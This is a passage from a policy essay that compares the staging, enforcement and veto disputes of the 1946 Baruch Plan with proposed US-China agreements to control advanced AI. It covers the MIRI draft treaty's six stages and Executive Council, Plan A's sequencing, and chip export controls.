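Both governments would prefer the completed deal to no deal, but working backward from the last stage shows why they would not reach it. After stage 2 the United States has 50 points and would drop to 20 if it gave up its bombs, so it keeps them. The Soviet government can predict this. Transferring its plants in stage 2 would therefore leave it at −30 with no stage 3 to follow, so it refuses. Without that transfer, the survey would only leave it 10 points worse off, so it refuses the survey too. The talks end before the first stage, with both sides at zero.

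Gromyko's order fails in the same way, with the roles reversed. If the United States gives up its bombs first, it falls to −30 and the Soviet Union rises to 50. A survey would then lower the Soviet Union to 40, and a transfer of its plants would lower it to 20, so it has no reason to allow either. The United States foresees this, so it keeps its bombs.

This can happen without malice on either side, as long as each suspects that the other would stop once stopping was to its advantage. The example leaves out things that might have made a government keep its promises, such as its reputation or the fear of war. It also assumes that each side knows how the other values the possible outcomes. In 1946 neither knew much about the other's intentions, which probably made the problem worse.

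### Smaller steps, simultaneous exchange and hostages

Smaller steps would help. Suppose the two sides split the exchange into ten equal rounds. In each round the Soviet Union opens a tenth of its mines and plants, losing 3 points and giving the United States 5. The United States then disposes of a tenth of its bombs, losing 3 points and giving the Soviet Union 5. Each side gains 2 points a round and still finishes with 20. If the United States cheats in any round, the Soviet Union loses 3 points instead of 30.

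Splitting the deal into ten small rounds does not quite solve the problem, because the United States can still save 3 points in the tenth round by keeping its last few bombs. Expecting this, a strictly rational Soviet government would skip the tenth round, a strictly rational American government would then skip its part of the ninth, and so on back to the start. Real governments might well risk 3 points for the chance of 20. For the deal to hold even between strictly rational governments, the United States would have to put up a hostage, meaning something of value that it forfeits if it quits. The hostage would have to be worth more than 3 points with ten small rounds, compared with more than 30 with three big stages.

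However, atomic secrets cannot be divided evenly into tenths. Surveyors might have found the most important Soviet plant in the first region they entered. The American stockpile was so small that its last tenth would have been one or two bombs, and two had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

If both sides could give things up at the same moment, neither would run the risk of going first. Henry Stimson had suggested something like this in September 1945, on his last day as Secretary of War. He suggested that the United States might offer the Soviet Union directly to stop all work on weapons if the Soviets did the same, and might impound its existing bombs if the two could agree on a ban. According to OSTI's account, the Cabinet was unenthusiastic and mostly discussed whether to share information. Without inspectors, the United States also could not have known whether Soviet work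 had stopped.

The proposal closest to a hostage came in answer to Byrnes's question about the bombs. Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively proposed that the United States keep producing bomb material but announce that it would not assemble it into bombs. It would store the material as bars, for later use in power stations, and invite international inspectors to inspect them once an inspection system was working. They wrote that the disadvantage to the United States was "merely" that it could not use the material without a period of preparation.

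Baruch's order gave the Soviet Union no such period. The proposal would have given Moscow something visible near the beginning and required Washington to give up little. It covered new material but made no definite provision for existing bombs, and inspectors would have come only after a system was in place. It was still a real concession, unlike anything in Baruch's proposals, and an American general who distrusted the Russians had signed it. It also fitted the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which left open when bomb-making would end.

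The consultants' plan to spread the Authority's plants among many countries would eventually have protected the Soviet Union, which could have seized the plants on its own soil if the system broke down. But during the transition, when the Soviet Union was most exposed, most of the plants would still have been in Tennessee and Washington State.

The Commission's majority promised smaller steps in general terms. Its first report called for a schedule that would proceed "step by step, in an orderly and agreed sequence". Its third report, in 1948, repeated the passage word for word, but nobody had written the schedule in the meantime. The majority said working out details was pointless until the Soviet Union accepted the basic principles of control. This is understandable after two years of refusals, but a schedule might have helped make the principles acceptable.

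Under the same passage, the Commission would have decided when one stage was complete and the next could start. Ten of its twelve members had sided with the United States in December 1946. The Soviet Union would have had to rely on them to rule, at some point, that it was time for the Americans to disarm.

By some accounts, the Soviet Union suggested later in 1948 that prohibition and control take effect together. This would have been a real change, since Gromyko was still putting prohibition first in June. But two treaties that take effect on the same day do not expose both sides equally, because a country can destroy a small stockpile in weeks, whereas the consultants expected the control system to take years to build. A fair version would have had to tie the disposal of the bombs to the inspectors' progress, and the two governments would then have had to negotiate stages again.

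### What the monopoly was worth

The longer the United States expected to be the only country with the bomb, the more it thought it was giving up. Surrendering the monopoly after five years was a large concession if it would otherwise last twenty. But if it would last only four, it would be gone before the last stage arrived, and it made sense to trade it early, while the United States could still get something in return.

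American estimates of how long the transition would take differed widely. The table assumes that the United States would have given up its last bombs in 1951, after a five-year transition.

| Who made the estimate | When others would catch up | Years of monopoly given up in 1951 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bush and Conant, 1944** | By 1948 | None |
| **Acheson-Lilienthal consultants, 1946** | Five to twenty years: 1951 to 1966 | None to 15 |
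| **Wallace, 1946** | Five or ten years, for several countries: 1951 to 1956 | None to 5 |
| **Groves** | One or two decades: about 1956 to 1966 | 5 to 15 |
| **What happened** | August 1949 | None |

In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the consultants rightly concluded from their wide range of estimates that international control would probably speed up the loss of the American monopoly but would not cause it. They thought the disclosures needed early on might shorten a rival's work by a year or so, or possibly not at all. They also warned that releasing information too cautiously could prevent the Authority from "ever coming to life". An American policy paper, since published by the State Department, likewise said that the United States' lead "will wane with the passage of time" and that the country should act before others had bombs.

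Baruch bargained as if time were on his side. Williams quotes him as saying that America could get what it wanted if it insisted: "After all, we've got it and they haven't". This was reasonable on Groves's figures, since a delay of two or three years would do the United States little harm and might wear the other side down, but on Bush and Conant's figures the same delay would use up most of what it had to bargain with.

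The Soviet leadership knew more about its own progress than Groves did. Wu thinks this progress probably made Moscow firmer and that Moscow probably saw an advantage in delay, although its negotiators in New York may not have known how the work was going. A government that expects its own bomb within a few years has little reason to open its mines now in return for American disarmament later. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his bomb anyway. Even a more willing leader would have had reason to wait, because the Soviet Union needed the American concession less each year.

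## The order of steps in AI control plans

The United States would also have an advantage to give up in an AI agreement, but it is a lead, not a monopoly. In 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. In December 2026 anyone can download a Chinese AI model about as good as the best American models of three months earlier. The American advantage in chips is much larger. Baruch wanted the United States to give up its advantage last. Under the MIRI draft agreement, it would do so partway through, when China stopped as well. Under Plan A, it would start giving it up near the beginning.

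### The American lead in models and chips

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight models' scores on a common index with the dates when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that model's score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

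This is only a rough measure of the gap between the two countries. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and he does not rank China's closed models separately. The gap also varies with the task. In October 2026, Barry measured it in cybersecurity for the research group Epoch AI. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model in that field, also Chinese, matched the closed models of six to seven months before. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the overall American lead at perhaps eight months. Even eight months is much shorter than the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet bomb.

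The gap in chips is wider and will probably last longer. The United States has received 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. They think American export controls make Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and found that Huawei's flagship AI data centre had about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

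A three-month lead in AI can last for years if both countries keep improving at the same pace, whereas the American atomic monopoly ended for good with the first Soviet test. An AI lead is also harder to give up. The United States could have dismantled its bombs, but an AI lead consists of methods, chips and skilled people, and a treaty would need separate terms for each.

Both plans are really about superintelligence, which does not exist yet, so the United States would mainly give up its better chance of building it first. A lead of a few months may not be worth much if AI progress stays fairly steady, but it could be decisive if AI systems take over AI research and speed it up, which the AI Futures team considers a serious possibility.

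### The six stages of the MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path to their treaty and describe this path as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". They give no dates and no test for when a stage is complete.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use it in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would also start tracking chips and share a little of what they found. In the second stage, each government would send the other a confidential annual report on its most consequential AI systems, covering their capabilities, hardware and data centre locations but not their weights or algorithms. Each side would also announce large training runs in advance. In the third stage, the two governments would negotiate the limits and test ways of monitoring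 chips.

Nobody would have to stop anything important until the fourth stage, when the treaty's limits on training, chips and research take effect. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and the sixth is for building superintelligence.

In the fourth stage, the United States would therefore lose its lead, or at least the chance to extend it. The table shows which side would be worse off if the other quit after each stage, which is the test that Baruch's order failed.

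| Stage just completed | If China quits | If the United States quits |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Joint declaration** | The US has lost very little | China has lost very little |
| **2. Yearly reports** | China knows more about American data centres | The US knows more about Chinese data centres and where their chips came from |
| **3. Negotiation and tests** | The US still has its lead | China is still behind |
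| **4. Halt** | The US restarts, having lost the time it took to notice | China restarts from behind, with far fewer chips |
| **5. Safety research** | China may build superintelligence first | The US may build superintelligence first |

The early stages are fairer than Baruch's because both sides would disclose the same kinds of information, but the same report can harm one side more. Chinese companies have relied partly on smuggled Nvidia chips, according to a commentator's newsletter, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026). An honest Chinese report on hardware would show American officials which smuggling routes to close. The Soviet Union had a similar but larger problem with the uranium survey.

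Either side could reverse the halt by restarting. Owners would keep their chips, and the largest data centres could become monitored facilities without being moved. Some researchers would have found other work, but the existing models would remain, including the better American ones. The main danger for the United States would be a secret restart. If China trained for three months at its old pace before anyone noticed, it could close the gap that Raschka measured.

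China would have more to fear from an open restart, since the United States has about seven times as much computing power. In 1946 the Soviet Union faced a similar imbalance, because the Americans would have kept the plants and staff to build new bombs.

The order of events within the fourth stage also matters. If the United States stopped training before inspectors had found most of China's chips, it would be relying on trust. Scher and colleagues partly deal with this by having each country's intelligence agencies estimate the other's chips before the treaty takes effect.

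The draft tries to discourage withdrawal. A country could withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but only after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to send its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment out of the country, or make them permanently unusable. The chips would then be a hostage in the sense used for the atomic example, and would be worth far more than a three-month gain.

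Holding a country's chips as a guarantee only works if the other side can take them, and a government set on racing would be unlikely to ship its chips abroad first. Scher and colleagues admit the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. They mention stronger arrangements that their draft does not adopt, such as giving each country a switch that permanently shuts off the other's chips, or requiring regular approval from several countries for the chips to keep running.

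The temptation to quit would probably be greatest at the end. During a long halt, a country that cheated would have to start a dangerous project almost from nothing. Once the fifth stage had produced a safe way to build superintelligence, a country could gain an enormous advantage by using it first. Scher and colleagues write only that "the world" would put the solutions into practice, without naming who would build the system. Washington and Beijing would not know what they would get from the last stage, so they would have trouble reasoning backward from it the way the two sides could in the 1946 example.

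### Plan A's order of steps

Plan A would begin with the joint American and Chinese controls on chips, first new ones and then existing ones. In Astral Codex Ten's description, companies would train better models from the early 2030s under a ceiling on capabilities, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once their systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use them to work on safety. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

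The United States would go first. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo described this step as the country regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match the rules. This is fairly safe, since Washington could repeal the rules if China refused.

Publishing research is much harder to undo. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* argues that everyone should be able to see the training code, model designs and results available to a company's own researchers, and to run the same experiments. In the scenario, the rule also covers Chinese companies by 2031, and foreigners immediately notice when one of them makes a breakthrough. But as long as American companies are ahead, more useful knowledge would flow to China than from it.

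If China then quit, the United States could stop publishing, but it could not recover what Chinese companies had already copied. Henry Wallace complained that the Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to disclose what it had before the Americans decided whether to continue. Plan A would put the United States in roughly the Soviet position, although it would still have more AI chips than China.

| Step just completed | If China quits | If the United States quits |
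|---|---|---|
| **Joint control of new chips** | The US can go back to controlling exports alone | China loses its say over the supply |
| **Audits of existing chips** | China knows where nearly all American chips are | The US knows where nearly all Chinese chips are |
| **Public research** | China keeps the American methods | China keeps the American methods but gets no new ones |
| **Shared rise in capabilities** | The US faces a near-equal | China is close behind, but with fewer chips |
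| **Pause in the mid-2030s** | China can race from an advanced position | The US can race from an advanced position |

Publication may give away less than it seems to. If Chinese companies are 93 days behind, publishing the methods behind the best public American models of December 2026 would help them do what they would probably manage by March anyway. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants made a similar judgment about early atomic disclosures, which they expected to save a rival a year or so at most. Plan A also aims to get most of its progress from larger training runs, so that there are fewer new algorithms to copy.

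The United States would lose more if American companies had much better methods that they kept private, or if their lead had grown by 2029. Plan A assumes that their lead will have grown, because that would make China want the deal. The larger lead would also mean that the United States gives up more by agreeing to it.

Once Chinese companies had caught up, China would also lose less by leaving the deal, since new American research is most useful to a country that is behind. At that point, Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to keep both sides in it.

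According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures team's own analysis gives the deal about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year, or 51 per cent over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. A government considering Plan A should therefore give almost as much thought to its position after a collapse as to its position in 2040 if the deal holds.

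The plan's supporters use the same risk to argue against moving slowly. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which it says lasted barely two years. It concludes that the two countries in the AI deal should get what they want from it within a decade or two.

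### Where export controls would fit

American export controls are the closest thing Washington has to a concession it can withhold or grant in stages. Since 19 November 2026, stricter rules have required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced AI chips to data centres that sell significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese companies had been using such data centres to rent chips they could not legally import.

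In October, the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's rented remote access to foreign chips in 2026 at the equivalent of one million H100s and gave a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

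Parekh writes that Washington and the American AI companies moved in November to also block smuggled chips and distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a better one. He shows the American lead growing to nine months as a result, up from between three and six. A longer lead would make the controls worth more in a negotiation, but nobody has had time to measure the effect.

Neither plan makes clear at which step the United States would ease its export controls. None of the MIRI draft's six stages mentions easing them, although the draft includes export controls among its tools against the spread of dangerous AI. Plan A would make the American controls joint at the first step, giving Beijing a say over who may buy chips. This seems early for the United States to share its strongest asset, though it could take the controls back if the deal failed, because the important chip factories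 outside China are in the United States or friendly countries.

The type of relief matters as much as the timing. Washington could license rented computing power for a few months at a time and stop if China broke its promises. It could not take back chips delivered to a Chinese company, just as it could not take back published research, although chips do go out of date. A cautious sequence would therefore allow renting first, in return for something like the yearly reports in the MIRI draft's second stage, and allow sales only to data centres that American inspectors could already monitor.

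Some American experts oppose any such trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States should reject "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. Under such a deal, China would get easier access to chips in return for safety commitments. The objection is strong if China only makes a promise, since it could break the promise and keep the chips. It is weaker if the chips go only to audited sites. Friedman, who is otherwise sceptical of Plan A, thinks conditional relief is worth trying.

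The controls will not keep their value forever. The Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* describes China as dependent on certain American chips but intent on replacing them with its own. Baruch overestimated how long the American nuclear advantage would last. If Somala and Bye are right about Huawei, the controls will keep their value until at least 2030, which is longer than the American lead in AI models would last if American companies stopped making progress.

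### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept

Friedman argues that a shared fear of AI is not enough to produce a deal that Washington and Beijing can both accept. Plan A offers China access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the front of AI development. He thinks Washington would refuse exactly these terms. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment. Monitoring could show whether each side was keeping its promises, but it would not make the terms acceptable.

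An example with invented points shows when he would be right. Suppose that avoiding an AI race is worth 20 points to the United States and 8 to China, and that inspections and limits would take 12 points from each. The United States would gain 8 points from a deal, but China would lose 4 and refuse. If the terms also shifted 6 points of advantage from the United States to China, each would gain 2 points. Any shift between 4 and 8 points would leave both better off than without a deal.

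If Washington valued avoiding the race at only 14 points, it could give away at most 2, while Beijing would still need at least 4. Any terms that attracted one government would put off the other, as Friedman expects. The American lead is the same in both cases, but the governments take the danger less seriously in the second. Together they value avoiding the race at 28 points in the first case and 22 in the second, and the deal costs them 24. The example assumes that one side gains exactly what the other gives up, which real negotiators could not count on.

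Chinese statements give some idea of how seriously Beijing takes the danger. On 16 November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese opinion, reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy.

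China's AI companies seem less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Both plans depend on fear of superintelligence, and jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. But the Carnegie Endowment notes that Chinese work on safety has grown since the first official talks with the United States, and that the Shanghai AI Lab now tests models for extreme risks.

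According to Friedman, Chinese leaders could fully understand the risks and still choose weaker AI under their own control over a stronger international system that exposed their research and limited their armed forces. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China would feel the need for a deal. China already leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, and the essay's author is unsure whether an eight-month lead in AI would let the United States dominate it or, if it would, whether Beijing would recognise the danger in time.

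A member of the AI Futures team conceded that the case for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he thought the United States would then have more reason to want one, since "the party falling behind" generally has more to gain from a deal than the leader.

This explains why one side might ask for a deal, but the other still has to agree. The Soviet Union was also behind in 1946, and it refused, partly because it expected to catch up. A country that is behind has a strong reason to bargain only if it expects to stay behind. The gap in chips gives China more reason to expect this than the gap in models does, so export controls could help persuade China to negotiate as well as give the United States something to offer. The AI Futures team's list of near-term policies includes export controls, according to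 the interview with Rodriguez and Cox.

Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. In the example, a threat that would leave Beijing 4 points worse off would be enough to make it accept without any shift of advantage. But China leads in rare earths and most metals, so it could threaten the United States too.

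The two leaders have at least begun to discuss the subject. President Trump met Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. As jacquesthibs points out, the Chinese record of the meeting is short and adds little. The new rule on rented chips took effect the day they met. The United States had just tightened its chip restrictions, its best bargaining asset, and neither government has said publicly what China would have to do to get them loosened.

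## The veto, voting and punishment, in 1946 and in AI control plans

An agreement also needs a way to decide whether someone has broken it and how the others will respond. In 1946 Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment, and Gromyko wanted to keep it. Several Americans thought the rule would make little difference either way. The same question arises for the AI plans because they depend on the United States and China, and neither can outvote the other.

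### Baruch's case against the veto

The veto would have let a permanent member block punishment for building an illegal bomb, whether it or an ally had built it. In his speech of 14 June, Baruch also argued that the year or less between the seizure of a plant and a finished bomb would be "all too short for extended discussion".

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants also expected about a year's warning and thought that was enough. Baruch disagreed. According to Wu, he estimated the warning at three months to a year and expected new technology to shorten it. He considered penalties essential and accepted that the ultimate penalty might be war.

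American officials had taken a different view of the veto a year earlier, when they helped write the Charter. They had looked for a formula that would let the Council override a single permanent member. But the administration would not let other countries send American forces to war without its consent, and it assumed Congress would not either. Wu thinks the bomb's destructive power and growing mistrust of Moscow probably changed their minds.

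The United States would also have lost less than it seems by giving up its veto. The Security Council had eleven members and needed seven votes to act. That December, nine of the eleven, including the United States, voted for the American-backed report in the UN Atomic Energy Commission. With that much support, the United States could expect to win almost any Council vote on atomic matters without a veto.

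### Gromyko's case for keeping it

The same numbers put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, since it could count on only one other vote, Poland's. The historian Nic Lewis, quoted by Summerscales, says the Soviets believed the United States had an unfair advantage there. Wu also notes that the Soviets knew they had little voting support in the United Nations as a whole.

This was more worrying because an American memorandum listed the acts that would count as serious threats to the peace, and Wu observes that they included virtually every possible breach. The list covered wilful interference with the Authority's work as well as building a bomb. If Soviet officials had turned back a party of surveyors, a majority that Moscow expected to be hostile could have treated this as a threat to the peace and chosen the punishment.

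In July 1946 Gromyko said it would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal" to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. He was defending a principle as well as a Soviet interest, since the founders of the United Nations had assumed that it could keep the peace only while the great powers acted together. The United States replied in its memorandum that the new rule would apply only to atomic energy, and that states would accept it freely by signing the treaty. This was legally correct, but Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu quotes, thought Moscow took the proposal as a decision "to attack the underlying basis of postwar settlements".

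Gromyko had no good answer to Baruch's main point, that the countries most able to build bombs could veto any attempt by the Council to punish them. His own plan left punishment to each state's laws. This might work against a company or a rogue official, but it is useless when the government itself is building the bomb.

### Whether the veto made any difference

Others doubted that Baruch's rule would work. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded his speech, then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". When Baruch consulted the American military chiefs, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz questioned whether punishments would be effective or acceptable, though General Spaatz of the air forces supported punishments.

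The groups led by Acheson and Lilienthal had unanimously opposed the idea when they met Baruch's team, apparently because they thought it unworkable in the political conditions of the time. They conceded that their own plan was only a warning device, but argued that absolute security was impossible. The consultants had assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war. One of them imagined the ruler of a country called Ruritania sending soldiers to throw out the Authority's staff and seize its factory. The ruler's scientists would need about a year to make a bomb. During that time the other countries would go to war with ordinary weapons, without taking a vote, and their aircraft would attack the factory first.

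Henry Wallace was blunter in a letter to Truman, calling the question of the veto "irrelevant" and saying that nobody should have raised it, according to a press report in Papers Past. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war.

This argument is convincing for a great power that sets out to build bombs. A Soviet veto would not have stopped the United States from going to war over a Soviet bomb program, and if the United States had been unwilling to fight, a vote of nine to two would hardly have made Stalin dismantle his plants. A vote might have helped to bring in hesitant allies, but the General Assembly, where no country had a veto, could have provided one.

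The American delegation found a legal way around the veto. Article 51 of the UN Charter lets states defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for the Security Council. The American memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. The Commission's December report kept part of this idea. Kihss summarised it as saying that a grave violation might give other countries the right of self-defence. With such a clause in the treaty, the United States could have accepted the Council's veto and given up very little.

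But the critics' argument does not cover small violations. Suppose a great power kept inspectors out of a mine for two months, or loaded more uranium into a reactor than its licence allowed. Nobody would start a war over this, but the other countries might want to suspend fuel deliveries or order extra inspections. If the offender could veto these measures, it could commit one small violation after another until it was close to having a bomb. To prevent this, the American proposal let the Council enforce lesser decisions as questions of procedure, on which no member had a veto.

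The argument is weakest for the Authority's daily work. The Authority would have had to grant licences, choose plant sites and decide where to send its surveyors. If any one of five governments could have blocked each of these decisions, it might never have started work.

The two sides had moved close together, though, on how to make everyday decisions. Gromyko accepted in December 1946 that inspectors could make them by majority vote. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment to let the control body decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which cases were appropriate, because the talks could then have moved on to the control body's powers, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch for insisting on his original proposal, but Baruch had resigned in January 1947, so his successors must share the blame for ignoring the amendment.

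| Decision | Would a veto have changed the result? | Positions by 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| **Punishing a great power that builds bombs** | Hardly: the others would fight or give way | Opposed |
| **Punishing a great power's ally** | A little: a veto would show that the great power meant to protect it | Opposed |
| **Penalties for a great power's small violations** | Yes: nobody would go to war over them | Opposed |
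| **The control body's daily work** | Yes: one government could stop it | Fairly close |

The most public quarrel was therefore over punishment, the decision for which the veto mattered least. Bechhoefer concluded that Baruch's stand on the veto let the Soviet Union oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". The Soviet government could defend the UN Charter without explaining why it would not admit inspectors.

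### Spreading the plants among nations

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report contained a safeguard that did not depend on a vote. The Authority would spread its reactors and separation plants among several countries in what the report called a "strategic balance". If the system broke down, each of the main powers would have some plants on its own soil, and none would be far ahead. Baruch kept this idea and added that the Authority should not store its uranium and plutonium in one place.

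Suppose that the United States and the Soviet Union each have two of the Authority's plants, and that either country would need twelve months to build a bomb after seizing a plant. If the Soviet government seizes its plants on 1 January and the United States seizes its own on 1 February, the Soviet Union gets its first bomb only one month before the United States, because that is how long the United States waited. If all four plants were in the Soviet Union, the United States would have to build new ones and might be years behind.

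This threat is easy to believe because, once the treaty had collapsed, a government would lose very little by seizing the plants on its own territory and would need nobody's permission. A government that expected its rivals to respond within weeks would have little to gain by moving first.

The arrangement had weaknesses. In 1946 only the United States knew how to turn plutonium into a working bomb, so countries with equal plants would not have been able to build bombs equally fast. A secret plant would have upset the balance, and countries without plants would have had to rely on an ally that had them. Because the response to a violation would have been to build more bombs, the arrangement would have kept the main powers from falling behind, but it would not have kept the world free of atomic weapons once a country broke the treaty.

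### The Executive Council in the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft agreement addresses the Soviet fear of a hostile majority. Its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint a Director-General to run the technical body. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions.

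Scher and colleagues want changes to need the agreement of only a few governments, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. They expect other powerful states might join the Council later, but each new member would add another veto. If each member had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, two members would both support it 81 per cent of the time, but five would all support it only 59 per cent of the time.

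Replacing consensus with majority voting would not help a Council of two, since every vote would end in agreement or a tie. The consequences of a tie matter more than the voting rule, and they vary a great deal from one decision to another.

| Decision | Who has to agree | If the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations** | Inspectors from both countries | The run does not start |
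| **Emergency change to a limit** | The Director-General can act alone for 30 days | The change lapses |
| **Challenge inspection** | Both Council members | No inspection |
| **Finding that a country has broken the agreement** | Both Council members | No finding and no penalty |
| **Attack on a project to build superintelligence** | Nobody except the country that attacks | The attack can go ahead |
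| **Amendment** | Both Council members | The agreement stays as it is |

An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve each training run in writing, at the site. If they disagreed, the run would not go ahead, which is the safe outcome. An American inspector could unfairly hold up a harmless Chinese project to help an American company, but China could do the same in return, which would give both countries a reason to behave reasonably. If they blocked each other's harmless runs anyway, the world would lose some useful models but would be no closer to superintelligence.

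A tied vote on a challenge inspection blocks it, which favours a member that is cheating. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in China, the Council could order an inspection only with China's consent. The draft's articles on the Council and on disputes do not suspend the vote of a member under suspicion. This is a worse form of the problem Baruch complained of, because the suspected member could block the search for evidence as well as the punishment.

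The MIRI draft borrows its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the Convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. If the draft used the same rule, neither Washington nor Beijing could block an inspection alone. Each might worry that the other would use inspections to spy, but the draft already guards against this by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country and by requiring the inspected country to approve the inspectors. With those limits, the extra veto seems hard to justify.

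A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The complaint could then go to the Council. If the Council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

Protective Actions are measures such as cyberattacks on an AI project, the seizure of chips, and air strikes on data centres. A country could take them without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. It would first have to try sanctions or appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency. It would also have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other countries would promise not to retaliate. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but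 an attacker that was a Council member could presumably block any finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues justify this by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, as the American memorandum did in 1946. They argue that governments would act against a mortal threat whatever the treaty said, and that a treaty that allows for such action can at least set limits on it. Baruch's critics had made a similar argument about war.

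The promise not to retaliate would probably hold if the target were a small country outside the agreement. It would be much less reliable if American missiles had just destroyed a data centre in China, which has nuclear weapons. The draft therefore has a strong response to a small state that races for superintelligence, but using it against a great power would be very dangerous. If one of the two Council members committed a smaller violation, such as hiding a few thousand chips, it could block almost every response the draft provides.

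The withdrawal rules have a similar gap. A departing country would have to send its AI chips to a place the Council approved. A departing Council member would apparently keep its vote during the year of notice, so it could reject every place the other side suggested. Under the draft, a country that has left is still subject to Protective Actions if it works on superintelligence. For the United States or China, the rule on giving up chips would therefore ultimately depend on the threat of an attack.

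Other governments would have less say under the MIRI draft than in 1946. Australia, Brazil and Egypt each had a vote in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and without the veto their votes in the Security Council could have helped to punish a great power. Under the draft, countries outside the Council could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the two founding members could change the agreement without them. This reflects realistically who controls the technology, but it may make other countries slower to join, and the plan needs nearly all of them.

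### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A has even fewer rules for settling disputes. Rodriguez and Cox explain that it would create no single global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could check what the others were doing.

In one example from the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model go on acquiring skills after its release. This could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety checks that test a model before release and assume that it will stay the same. The Chinese regulators think it is fine, while the American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, countries in the scenario ban a training method when most of them think it unsafe, with each country's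 opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

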